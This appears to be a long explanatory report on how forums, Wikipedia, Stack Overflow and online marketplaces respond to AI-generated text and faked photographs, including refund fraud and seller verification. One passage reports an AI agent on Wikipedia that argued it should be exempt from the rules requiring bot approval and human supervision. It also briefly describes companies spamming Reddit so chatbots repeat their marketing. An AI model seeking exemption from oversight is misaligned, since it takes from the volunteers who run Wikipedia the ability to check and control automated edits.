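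The group's rule did not help expose the experiment. But once the facts were known, the moderators could complain to the university and to Reddit that the researchers had broken a published rule, and nobody had to debate whether the comments had been helpful or well argued.

The moderators of r/Biohackers, a group about supplements and experimental drugs, said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been covertly spamming the group, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The companies wanted chatbots to pick up the posts and repeat them to people who asked for advice, so the posts could help sales even if few members believed them. Marketers call this tactic answer engine optimisation.

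In 2026 the moderators banned new posts on both subjects and confined discussion to weekly threads. Anyone can see whether a post is about peptides, so this rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on AI text or hidden advertising. Moderators also have one page to watch instead of hundreds. But a member with an honest question about peptides can no longer post it separately.

### Stack Overflow: who may act on a suspicion

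Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. They explained that too many of the answers were wrong but looked plausible, and that people could post them in great numbers with little effort. The site relies on volunteers with some expertise to read and vote on answers, and they couldn't keep up with thousands of plausible but bad ones. The ban let moderators remove an answer because ChatGPT wrote it, whatever its merits, and suspend people who kept posting such answers.

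At the end of May 2023, Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow, told moderators to stop acting on most suspicions of AI use. It argued that detectors were unreliable and that moderators were suspending people who had written their own answers. Some of its evidence came indirectly from the drafts that the site saves automatically as someone types. Pasted answers leave few drafts, and the company used this to estimate that AI answers had become much rarer than the number of suspensions implied. Critics pointed out flaws in the estimate, and people do also write their own answers in other programs and paste them in.

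On 5 June many of the volunteers went on strike. They stopped handling reports and closing bad questions, and some switched off the tools they had built to catch spam. They objected that the new standard of evidence made the ban almost unenforceable, and that their private instructions were stricter than the version the company published. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on indicators that would again allow moderators to remove answers and suspend users.

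Detectors in 2023 did wrongly flag people's work as AI-generated, and the company had good reason to worry about that, since every lost contributor hurt it. But a ban protects nobody if moderators may act only on near-certain proof, which hardly ever exists. The settlement returned the decision to moderators, who knew the site and could weigh several weak signs together.

By 2025 the temporary ban had become a standing policy that covered every generative tool. It also forbade using AI to reword an answer the poster had already written, which affects people who know the solution but struggle to explain it in English. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study which found that banning generative AI on Stack Exchange reduced the volume and quality of questions and answers. Chatbots were drawing users away from the site in the same period, which makes the ban's effect hard to isolate.

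### Wikipedia: from a list of signs to grounds for deletion

Wikipedia's editors have written the most detailed rules. They started in 2023 by forming WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair poor AI-generated text, and later added rules and software.

| In effect from | Measure | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Speedy deletion | Leftover chatbot phrases, or invented or nonsensical citations | An administrator can delete the page without the usual discussion |
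| 5 December 2025 | Edit filter for text | Patterns that suggest AI writing | Software logs the edit |
| 20 March 2026 | Ban on AI article text | Using a language model to generate or rewrite an article, with two exceptions | Editors can remove the text |
| 2026 | Presumptive removal | An editor's history of AI use | Others can undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one |
| 16 September 2026 | Edit filter for citations | Hints that AI supplied a source | Software logs the edit |
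| 24 September 2026 on English Wikipedia, 8 October on the others | Paste warning | Hidden chatbot code in pasted text | The person sees a warning and decides whether to keep the text |

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing page, compiled by volunteers, lists overuse of "moreover" and em dashes, promotional words such as "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks. It also explains that AI prose tends to sound alike because a language model produces statistically likely text, replacing odd, specific facts about a person with general praise that would suit almost anyone. These signs help editors decide which articles to examine, but plenty of people write this way too, and word processors insert curly quotation marks automatically.

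Detection software has the same weakness when used as a reason for deletion. In 2024, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* used two detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles written before the release of ChatGPT's underlying model. They flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. At 5%, 1,000 new articles would produce 50 flags, about ten of them on human writing, so an administrator who deleted everything flagged would be wrong about one time in five. Detectors have improved since, but Wikipedia's editors still advise against relying on them alone.

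The speedy-deletion rule of August 2025, known as criterion G15, is deliberately much narrower. Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a week of discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, the project's own summary, describes G15 as covering pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that apparently had no reasonable human review. An administrator needs to find one of these signs:

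- **Text addressed to the person using the chatbot**, such as an opening line that hands over the finished article, or a remark about when the model's training ended.
- **References that do not exist**, such as links that never worked, book numbers that fail a validity check, or article identifiers that lead nowhere.
- **References that make no sense**, such as a paper about beetles cited in an article on computer science.

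A leftover phrase is strong evidence of both AI use and carelessness, since anyone who had read the page through would have deleted it. It is also the easiest sign to remove, so it mostly identifies people who aren't trying to hide anything.

### Why invented citations are better evidence than style

Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and everyone who checks should get the same answer. Part of the check is arithmetic, because the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is there to catch mistakes. The digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, must add up to a multiple of 10. A made-up number passes this test only one time in ten.

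If 2% of the ISBNs people copy from real books contain a typo that makes them fail the checksum, an invented ISBN is 45 times as likely to fail as a real one (90% versus 2%). Two failures in the same article are about 2,000 times as likely if both numbers are invented than if both are real, assuming the errors are independent. The ratios for signs based on style are far lower, and they change whenever a company updates its model. Under G15, editors are expected to allow for typos and dead links, and not to treat a single bad reference as conclusive.

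An accusation of inventing a citation is also easier to contest than one of sounding like a chatbot, because an honest author can name the page of the book. A fabricated reference is a good reason to remove the material whoever invented it, because Wikipedia requires that readers can check what they read. When an administrator learns that a person wrote a deleted article, the deletion was probably still right if the sources were fabricated, but it removed good work for no reason if the only grounds were style.

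However, the rule misses most AI text. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, Wiki Education, whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, examined 178 of its participants' articles that the AI detector Pangram had flagged. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. To catch this, editors have to find and read the source, which can take an hour for a single paragraph. As chatbots get better at searching the web, invented references should become rarer, leaving editors with more of this slower work.

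Catching AI text early helps because staff can discuss it with the writer before readers see it. In late 2025, Wiki Education received 1,406 alerts for possible AI text in its participants' work, and only 314 of them concerned live articles.

### The 2026 ban and bulk removal

Until March 2026, English Wikipedia's only general guideline on AI writing was one sentence against using language models to create new articles from scratch. It did not prohibit using a chatbot to add ten paragraphs to an existing article. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors had seen the guideline as a placeholder. On 20 March, editors replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2 according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, which describes editors as overwhelmed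 by reports about AI. Some other reports give the vote as 44 to 2. German Wikipedia had passed a ban in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds.

English Wikipedia's ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of the suggestions after checking them, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. According to the guideline, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), even a copyedit can change a sentence's meaning so much that its source no longer supports it. The guideline also notes that some people naturally write like a language model, and it requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone imposes sanctions.

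The translation exception needs close watching. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* describes how the non-profit Open Knowledge Association paid editors from the Global South just under $400 to translate articles with the help of chatbots. Editors found faults in some of the translations. AI translations on Wikipedia have swapped sources and added unsourced sentences, which a reader who knows only English is unlikely to notice.

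Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* that March also saw the first block of an account that declared itself an AI agent. The account, TomWikiAssist, said it ran on Claude. It created an article and argued that an agent was more than a bot, so it should be exempt from the long-standing rules requiring bots to have approval and human supervision. Editors could easily identify the agent because it had announced what it was. An undeclared agent would have been harder to find, and Bluerasberry and colleagues note that agents are now cheap and easy to set up.

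When one person has added AI text to hundreds of pages, checking every sentence could occupy volunteers for months. Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, if editors have established that the person has a history of AI use. The edits must match the timing and pattern of ones that editors have already judged very likely to be AI-generated, and whoever removes them must link to the discussion that justified it. Editors presume that people wrote any edits made before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. If the person is blocked, they must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, before their edits are removed. If the person is an article's only significant contributor, others can propose deleting it, and an administrator may do so after five days if nobody objects.

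Anyone can restore the text, but they must then review all of it, confirm that the sources support it and take responsibility for the result. This is the clearest case of a rule shifting the burden of proof from people who doubt a paragraph to people who want to keep it. Some accurate material will disappear because nobody has time to check it. The rule also depends heavily on the first finding against the editor, since a mistake there would affect everything else they wrote.

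Such mistakes can be hard to correct. In a forum discussion titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly their own work. They complained to the site's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, without success so far. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, and there seems to be no published rate of wrongful removals. Deletion logs are public, so anybody could count the pages removed under G15, but it is harder to judge whether those deletions were correct because ordinary readers can't see deleted pages.

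### Filters and a warning at the moment of pasting

Wikipedia's edit filters check each edit against certain conditions and log any edit that matches. A filter for possible AI text has run since December 2025, and one for citations that AI may have supplied since September 2026. Links copied from ChatGPT, for example, often end with a tag naming chatgpt.com as the referring site. The tag is good evidence that somebody used a chatbot, but they may only have used it to find a source, which the ban allows. A match is therefore a reason to check whether the source supports the sentence.

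The paste warning uses another trace, the hidden formatting code that text copied from a chatbot's web page can carry and that identifies the service. Wikimedia's developers decided in November 2024 that this code changed too often to be useful. They later found that popular chatbots were still adding it and went ahead, according to their planning page on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*. When people paste such text into an article, they see a warning that it may be AI-generated and choose whether to keep it.

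The developers expected to miss many cases. In a test of an early version on a phone, pasting from the clipboard did not trigger the warning. The check also missed text copied with the copy button in Claude or ChatGPT. Anyone can avoid the check by stripping out the formatting before pasting. It is meant for newcomers who don't know the rule, and it reaches them before they have published anything, when they can still easily change their mind. They see a question rather than an accusation, so a false alarm does less harm than a deletion would.

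### Judging the text or where it came from

The alternative to these rules is to judge a text only by its quality, regardless of who or what wrote it. A correct, well-sourced paragraph helps readers even if a model produced it. This approach requires no AI detection and penalizes nobody for their writing style. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, take a similar view of health forums, where they consider outright bans and compulsory disclosure rigid and impractical. They suggest that communities assess how well AI replies follow their norms and write rules to address the failures.

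They tested this by having GPT-4, now several generations old, reply to posts from five Reddit groups about recovery from opioid use, and another model judged the replies. About 85% avoided overloading the reader with information and 60% offered reassurance, but 35% broke the norm against telling people what to do, and 40% didn't fit what the person needed. A newer model might well do better on all of these, but some of the norms assume a human writer. For example, members of a recovery group are expected to share their own experiences, which a model can do only by making them up.

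Several moderators in the 2023 interviews objected on similar grounds. One from r/changemyview asked how anyone could change a poster's view if the poster had only supplied ChatGPT's. r/WritingPrompts exists so that people can practise writing, and generating a story, however good, gives them no practice. Better models don't remove the objection in such groups, because members also care who did the writing.

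For sites that mainly want accurate information, the argument for bans is that checking takes too much work. Judging each text on its quality is fair, but a person with a chatbot can produce in a minute what takes a volunteer an hour to check. Stack Overflow's moderators ran into this problem in the first week. Judging every text on its merits could work on a site with few submissions and many expert readers, but not on Wikipedia, where anyone can edit and volunteers do most of the checking.

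Three of the moderators interviewed in 2023 said AI could help people who write in a second language. One from r/AskHistorians had no objection to an expert on Germany writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it, since the knowledge was still the expert's own. Stack Overflow's ban on AI rewording rules this out. English Wikipedia lets sufficiently fluent writers use AI to copyedit their drafts, but its translation exception covers only articles that already exist on another Wikipedia. A historian who drafts a new article in Spanish and has a model translate it would break the rule as worded, unless they published it on Spanish Wikipedia first.

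A volunteer commenting on the paste warning wrote that a decent amount of the AI use on English Wikipedia comes from people who aren't confident writing in English. The volunteer suggested that the warning could point them to the Wikipedia in their own language, but wasn't sure this would be appropriate. Some of them would probably do better work there, though English Wikipedia would lose contributors who know places and subjects it covers badly.

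## Photographs as proof in sales and refund disputes

Many hobby forums run classified pages, where a member who believes a fraudulent post can lose several hundred dollars. Buyers usually deal with a private person far away, so sellers of watches, camera lenses and hunting gear often supply a timestamp, a photograph of the item beside a piece of paper with the seller's username and the date written on it.

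### What a timestamp shows

The username on the note stops a scammer from simply copying photographs from somebody else's listing, since the note would show the wrong name. The date stops a seller from reusing a picture after the item has gone. If the photograph is genuine, the person using that account had the item in front of a camera around that date.

A timestamp, a photo of the item beside a dated note, showed only that the seller had the item at hand. The seller might have borrowed or stolen it. The photo could not show whether a watch was counterfeit or a lens had a jammed focus ring, and a seller who owned the item could still take the money and send nothing. Timestamps were useful anyway because scammers with nothing to sell, probably the most common kind, could not easily produce one, even if they had hacked an account with years of good feedback.

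Image generators have mostly removed that obstacle because they can insert a new note into a copied picture of someone else's watch. This is why the note in the earlier likelihood-ratio example lost nearly all its value as evidence.

### Racing the forger

Some buyers and forums have turned to challenge and response, which works only with the right time limit. Suppose that an honest seller needs time h to respond and a convincing forgery takes time f. A time limit T separates the two only if

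h < T < f.

When a forgery took an evening of photo editing, almost any time limit for sending a photo would work. An honest seller might need two minutes to fetch the item, write a note and take the picture, so a ten-minute limit would have stopped most forgers. If forging the picture takes less time than taking a real one, no limit works, because one short enough to stop the forger also stops the honest seller.

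Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to make a convincing fake timestamp, but OpenAI's tool can make a low-quality picture in six seconds. *Fighting Scams with Crumpled Timestamps and Expiring Codes*, a discussion on the hunting forum Rokslide, covers most of the timestamp variants that buyers and forums have tried or proposed.

| Check | Time the seller has | What a forger must do in that time |
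|---|---|---|
| Note with name and date | Unlimited | Make one still picture |
| Crumpled note | Unlimited | Make one still picture with creased paper |
| Note with an expiring code | About 3 minutes | Make one still picture that includes the code |
| Objects arranged during a phone call | A few minutes, while talking | Make one still picture of a scene nobody could foresee |
| Live video | A second or two per request | Alter moving pictures while following instructions |

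A crumpled note is harder to fake by pasting lettering onto a photograph, because creases bend the handwriting and cast small shadows. Crumpling probably does much less to stop an image generator, which can draw the paper and the writing together. Sellers also know the requirement in advance, so a forger can keep trying until the picture looks right.

A Rokslide member proposed that the forum set a deadline by issuing a code with each listing, valid for perhaps three minutes, which the seller would have to write on the note. The proposal relied on scammers needing hours to build a fake listing. At six seconds a picture, three minutes would allow up to 30 attempts, though a forger would lose some of that time writing requests and inspecting the results. An honest seller whose rifle is in a locked safe might miss the deadline and need a second code, but issuing new codes freely would also give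 forgers more time.

For larger purchases, another member asks the seller to phone when the item is at hand. The member finds out which room the seller is in, then describes a picture for the seller to text before the call ends, such as the item on a plate with a rolled-up towel and a car key. An image generator can draw a plate and a towel as easily as a note, so the protection comes mostly from surprising the seller, who would have to make a fake while keeping up the conversation. The request is stronger if the buyer can check the new picture against something, such as the listing photos. If the listing shows a scratch on one side of a rifle stock, for example, a new picture of the scratch from behind has to match it, and a forger working from copied photographs would have to guess how it looks from that angle.

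This buyer reports that every seller has complied and nobody has cheated them. That is encouraging, but there is no record of the test catching a scammer. It may have deterred scammers, or the buyer may have met only honest sellers. If one listing in 20 were a scam, a buyer who chose 20 listings at random would meet no scammers about 36% of the time.

Live video is the hardest of these checks to fake and the most informative. A buyer can ask the seller to turn the item over, switch it on and read out the serial number, which helps check both the item's condition and whether the seller has it. But both people have to be free at the same time, and the seller may have to show a stranger the inside of their home and repeat the call for every serious buyer. A seller with several interested buyers will be tempted to choose the one who asks for the least proof.

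### Why Rokslide members voted against a rule

The Rokslide proposal would have required timestamps on crumpled paper in all classified listings. Members rejected it 11 to 5, though that is too few votes to generalize to the whole forum. Two argued that image tools would soon be able to fake the paper, and one of them expected this by "next week's AI learning cycle". Others disliked forced regulation or thought that buyers who ignored obvious warnings should take responsibility for their losses. One advised dealing only with active members who have feedback, and waiting to see whether a seller returns to the post and sounds like their usual self.

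The proposer supported the rule by saying that scams had almost disappeared from a watch forum since it began requiring crumpled notes. This is one member's report, and it doesn't include figures or name the forum. Even if it is accurate, the scammers may have moved to forums that don't require a note, in which case the rule protected buyers on the watch forum but exposed buyers elsewhere to more scams.

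The objection about better image tools is a good one against crumpled paper but much weaker against challenges that buyers invent. Under a compulsory rule, every scammer knows exactly which picture to prepare, whereas a request for a plate and a car key is hard to foresee. But buyers have to know enough to ask, and newcomers, who most need the protection, are less likely to ask than experienced members. A rule also saves buyers the embarrassment of implying that a seller is a crook. One supporter pointed out that the forum could drop the rule if it didn't help.

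### When the buyer sends the photograph

A buyer who doubts a listing can decline to buy and miss only a good deal. Once the goods have arrived, a dispute leaves someone with a loss. If a customer sends a photograph of mouldy fruit, the seller can't inspect the fruit, and an honest customer may have no other proof.

For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people about such disputes, including 17 merchants and 13 platform workers (one person had done both jobs). Most had worked with Taobao, Pinduoduo or Douyin, three of China's largest shopping platforms. These platforms often let customers get a refund without returning the goods, an arrangement known as refund-only. This avoids the cost of shipping back cheap or perishable items, and platforms can automate it. But merchants cannot opt out, and they usually bear the loss.

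Zhang and colleagues found fraud at four stages of a sale:

- **Before shipping**, organised groups use many accounts to collect coupons and subsidies. AI helps them invent profiles and purchase histories that look human.
- **During a dispute**, buyers submit fabricated pictures of mould, cracks or leaks, or forged messages in which the merchant seems to agree to a refund. One merchant found that somebody had used the same doctored photograph to claim from four shops.
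- **During a return**, buyers take advantage of refunds that arrive before the merchant has inspected anything. Some send back a counterfeit, and others have the courier turn the parcel around.
- **In messages**, buyers threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators, or persuade the merchant to pay them privately and then claim a second refund through the platform.

Much refund fraud needs no AI. Interviewees also described buyers who ripped holes in clothes, broke mirrors, or photographed the broken part of a necklace whose other parts they could reuse. AI mainly draws in more people, since they lose nothing if a claim fails. "If they lose, they still keep the item", one merchant said of these buyers.

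Destroying the goods used to be a way of settling such disputes honestly, since nobody gains by keeping a ruined dress. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a clothes seller named Li Ran who agreed to refund a customer who said a garment didn't fit, provided that the customer cut it up first. In the photograph the customer sent, the cut had perfectly regular teeth, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When Li listed these faults, the customer dropped the claim, but filed it again the next day and asked the platform to step in, and the platform paid.

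### Asking for more evidence

Merchants can often best dispute a picture by drawing on their knowledge of the product. When a customer claimed that a zip had come off a new garment, one interviewee rejected the claim because the garment's construction made that impossible. This approach works even when the picture shows no sign of being fake, but a careful cheat will choose a fault that does happen, and honest customers sometimes receive goods with very strange faults.

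Merchants also ask for video or for photographs from several angles, because generators can struggle to keep an object consistent between views. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that people usually cannot fabricate these extra pictures. In a widely reported case from November 2025, a customer claimed that a delivery of live crabs had died and sent videos as proof, but the number of male and female crabs changed between clips. Live recording leaves less time to fabricate footage, although Zhang and colleagues note that fraudsters can replace a phone's camera feed with prepared video.

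One merchant says that most customers decline to film themselves opening a parcel. A refusal doesn't prove fraud, since honest customers also throw away rotten fruit or can't be bothered to make a video over a few yuan. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of claims are fraudulent, and that 90% of cheats and 60% of honest customers refuse. Among 100 claims, nine cheats and 54 honest customers would refuse. A merchant who rejected all of those claims would turn away six honest customers for every cheat.

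Some merchants test a refund claim by offering an exchange or a return. One said that the customers they suspected refused both because they wanted money. For clothes, this is a better test than asking for a video, since an honest customer has some reason to accept. It is of little use for fresh food, which customers don't want to post back.

General detection tools have not settled many disputes. One merchant said that using AI to catch AI never felt convincing, and a platform worker said that staff had been told to be vigilant but not how. A lawyer told 肖 that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy original file data that might have helped a seller. Signed camera files could preserve some of that data, if buyers had them and platforms kept the signatures intact.

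### Who pays when proof costs more than the goods

Twelve of the 17 merchants said that gathering evidence cost them far more than making a claim cost the customer. One fruit seller earns about one yuan (roughly 14 US cents) per order. If a box sells for 20 yuan, one false refund wipes out the profit from about 20 orders. But an hour spent assembling shipping records and arguing with the platform could easily cost more than 20 yuan, so it can be rational to give the refund even when the seller is certain that the picture is fake.

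A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan generally went through directly, as an "internal loss". In other cases the merchant paid, and appeals were hard to win. Platforms also score merchants on how fast they reply and how customers rate them, so a merchant who argues may sell less afterwards. Eleven of the merchants described managing this risk, often by paying customers off. One thought a bad review cost more than selling several items brought in.

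A merchant who fights a faked claim can lose much more than the price of the goods. Wang Xinran, a porcelain seller in 肖's report, spent days on one such claim, asking a courier to record packing videos, consulting the police and repeatedly contacting the platform. Her shop added no new products during that time. The customer had threatened her after being caught.

Small refund claims can add up to a crime. A court in Hengshan County, Hunan, convicted a man of fraud for using AI-generated pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to get more than 100 refunds. The fruit, worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300), was undamaged, and he resold it. The average claim was around 160 yuan, and no single seller would have seen the whole pattern unless most of the orders came from one shop.

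A platform can spot a customer who repeatedly reports rotten fruit more easily than an individual seller can. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor interviewed in the same report, proposed having software handle ordinary small claims while people review those from new accounts, frequent claimants and large orders. Reviewers would compare the customer's picture with the seller's original photographs, packing video and delivery records. This directs the extra work to the claims where it is most likely to help, but new customers with real complaints would wait longer.

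Fraudsters can avoid such scrutiny by spreading their claims over several platforms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms share fingerprints of disputed pictures (short codes computed from each image) but not customers' personal data. That would catch the photograph sent to four shops, but probably not a fraudster who generates a new picture for each one. Ten of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules hindered shared fraud databases.

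### Cases elsewhere, and how little anyone has measured

On Airbnb, the property owner is often the one who sends the photograph. *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image* (Walker, 2026) describes a host who used a fake picture of a disgusting toilet against a guest. In 2025 a host in Manhattan claimed more than £12,000 from a guest for damage, but the host's pictures of a cracked table didn't match each other. Airbnb first told the guest to pay over £5,000, then reversed its decision after the *Guardian* asked about the case. Guests are worse off than Chinese fruit sellers in one respect, because few guests photograph every table and mattress before they leave.

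In August 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Oszukują na Vinted z pomocą AI. Platforma radzi, co powinni zrobić sprzedający* reported that people were using AI to cheat on Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, and that the company had issued advice to sellers. Complaints about eBay seem to come mostly from individual sellers, whose claims are hard to check. But all 14 platforms that Zhang and colleagues compared, including eBay, allow refunds without a return in at least some cases, so people could cheat there too.

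None of this shows how common AI-assisted refund fraud is. Zhang and colleagues say their interviews can't establish it, and the outside figures they cite measure something broader. In one industry survey, for instance, 57% of merchants said refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year. That figure counts merchants rather than claims and doesn't separate AI from older methods.

Merchants' own tallies of fake photographs could be too low, because they leave out every fake that fools the merchant, or too high, because they include genuine complaints that look suspicious. Experienced merchants may do better than Tan and colleagues' volunteers, who rejected more than a third of genuine dispute photographs, but merchants rarely find out whether a customer they turned down was honest.

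### Etsy's unaltered photograph

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, announced on 22 October 2026 that most listings must include at least one unaltered photograph of the actual item against a real background. Rijo (2026) explains in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* that sellers may add pictures edited or made with AI if they accurately represent what the buyer will receive. Etsy also banned listings generated by bots without human involvement, and AI-written patterns, recipes and other instructions. Anyone selling instructions must show a real result made by following them.

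Etsy had a commercial reason to act. It said that many active buyers couldn't tell which items involved AI-generated content, and that this was one of the top three barriers to their shopping there more often (Morton, 2026, *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*). Crochet patterns had caused particular anger. In Creative Bloq's *Etsy's crackdown on AI slop is welcome*, Kara Lynne, a full-time creator, describes buying a pattern that turned out to be entirely AI-generated, made no sense and didn't match the promised result. A buyer may discover these faults only after buying the yarn and spending hours on the work.

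Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) describes the exceptions Etsy made to its photo rule for goods that cannot meet it as written. Sellers who print their own designs on standard mugs or T-shirts may use demonstration pictures. Digital products need a preview of their contents. Sellers who make things to order have no finished item to photograph, so they must show examples they made earlier.

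Sellers' main practical objection is to Etsy's strict definition of an unedited picture. Morton reports that the definition rules out cropping, resizing, straightening and any change to lighting or exposure, even if the edit would not mislead anyone. Sellers who have never used generative AI may have to change how they work. Phones also sharpen pictures and adjust exposure automatically, and Etsy has not explained how it would distinguish that processing from a deliberate edit.

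Andrei Hagiu, a professor who studies platform strategy, says in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) that determining how a picture was made is costly and that enforcement "will inevitably be imperfect". Etsy plans to improve its detection tools and make misleading AI pictures easier to report. Even a low false positive rate would wrongly cast suspicion on many of the site's nearly six million sellers. Perhaps for this reason, Etsy will at first use reports of AI misuse only to improve its systems, and the reports won't automatically lead to penalties, according to Radar Digital. Rijo found no effective date in Etsy's announcement and no penalties for individual violations.

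Enforcing the accuracy of a picture is easier than proving that it is unedited. A buyer who receives a cracked brown vase can compare it with the smooth blue one in the listing, and neither the buyer nor Etsy needs to know how the picture was made. Sellers can be liable for a refund if an item differs materially from its pictures. That liability doesn't help buyers before they pay, but it gives sellers a reason to post accurate pictures whether or not software can detect edits.

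The rule has another gap, because an unaltered photograph of a real item may belong to someone else. Old-fashioned timestamps were designed to close that gap. Sataua interviewed a buyer who paid $4.38 for plans to build the picnic table shown in an Etsy listing. The plans were for a different table and were available free from an industry group, and the photograph belonged to a furniture company that hadn't given permission to use it. The seller refunded the money, but the buyer said the listing was still up about a year and a half after the purchase. It isn't clear that AI was involved. A handwritten note with the shop's name would at least have required the seller to obtain or forge their own picture.

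Hagiu would separate permission to sell on Etsy from certification, so that sellers could trade before Etsy had settled every question about how they made their goods. Other critics think the company acted late. Creative Bloq regrets that a marketplace for handmade goods had to tell sellers to show the real product.

A dispute over AI training has become mixed up with these complaints. *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules* (Okeke, 2026) reports that Etsy's terms will allow the company and its partners to train AI on sellers' content from 16 December 2026, and that some artists have closed their shops in protest. They fear that AI developers will make their designs easier to copy, which is a different objection from disliking the photo rule. But the issues overlap because Etsy says it will use the technology partly to detect fraud, so sellers who want better protection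 from fakes may be asked to supply the pictures that train it.

### Returns, inspection and escrow

If a photograph can't settle a dispute, the refund can depend on the buyer returning the item. This removes most of the profit from a false claim, because a dishonest buyer can no longer keep both the item and the money. It also adds a cost to every honest claim, and a simple model shows when that cost is worthwhile.

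Suppose that a seller refunds P on each claim, that return shipping and handling cost the seller S, and that faulty goods are worthless once returned. Suppose also that having to return the goods deters every cheat. If a share q of claims is fraudulent, refunding without a return costs P per claim. Requiring a return costs (1 − q)(P + S), because only honest claims remain and each now includes shipping. Returns are therefore cheaper for the seller when

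q > S/(P + S).

With shipping and handling at 10 yuan, requiring returns on a 20-yuan item saves money only if more than a third of claims are false. For a 300-yuan item, the threshold is about 3%. Refund-only policies therefore make sense for cheap goods even when some customers are known to abuse them.

The model overstates how well requiring returns prevents fraud, since Zhang and colleagues' interviewees described people who sent back counterfeits or intercepted the parcel. Withholding refunds until the merchant has inspected the returned goods would stop most of that, but honest customers would then go without both the goods and their money for days or weeks. Some would give up on small claims, which would save the seller money. A fall in refund claims after a platform starts to require returns therefore doesn't prove that fraud has fallen by the same amount.

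Merchants can also create a record before the goods leave. One interviewee had surveillance footage of every shipment, which helped refute claims, though such footage can't show an item's condition on arrival. Zhang and colleagues propose putting a unique, tamper-evident marker in each parcel and requiring photographs of damage to include it. This would stop a buyer from using one picture against several shops. It would do less against a buyer who photographs the real parcel with its marker and then digitally adds damage, because the rest of the picture would be genuine.

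An independent inspector can usually tell whether an item such as a watch is counterfeit, which a timestamped photograph cannot show. Under eBay's authentication service, sellers of certain expensive goods, such as watches, handbags and trainers, send them to a specialist who checks them before they go on to the buyer. The inspector's record also helps if the buyer later claims that the item arrived in a different condition. But somebody has to pay for the inspection and the extra shipping, and delivery takes longer. Inspection suits goods that are valuable and fairly standard, and is not practical for something like a box of fruit.

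Escrow protects buyers from sellers who take the money and disappear. A third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, so a scammer with nothing to send never gets paid, and the buyer has much less need to know whether the listing photograph is genuine. One Rokslide member had used the escrow service GunTab to sell pistols and later an expensive item on another forum, and thought it protected both sides for a small fee. The member also recommended a video call and a payment method with buyer protection.

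Escrow does not settle disputes about an item's condition. If a buyer says that a rifle scope arrived cracked, the escrow company has to decide whom to believe, and it may well start by asking for a photograph. On Chinese platforms, customers pay the platform rather than the merchant. This protects them from sellers who never ship, but it also lets the platform refund a disputed payment before the merchant has seen any damage. Holding payments moves some of the risk from buyers to sellers, who also have to wait for their money.

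The lawyer in 肖's report pointed out that merchants eventually recover fraud losses through higher prices, so honest customers pay for fraud even when nobody adds a check. Checks are worth their cost mainly on expensive goods. Someone selling a $1,500 rifle scope may hardly notice a fee and a few days' delay, but the same protection could cost more than a $15 pair of gloves. Small sales therefore still depend on photographs and on what the buyer can find out about the seller.

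## Reputation, vouching and barriers for newcomers

Once anyone could use a language model to write well, a stranger's record became more important. Many communities stopped accepting contributions from people who had no record.

### What employers lose when anyone can send a good letter

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short letter called a proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure tailoring, they had a language model compare proposals with the job posts on nine points, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five points concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details. The other four concerned general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. The score was

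s = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. A worker who had sent almost the same text to another employer got no tailoring points.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By spring 2024, the same difference was worth $14.85. Employers had good reason to value tailoring less. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, time spent still predicted a five-star rating, but tailoring did not. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longest were the least tailored. Employers never see how long a worker spends on an application, so they had lost their only way to judge it.

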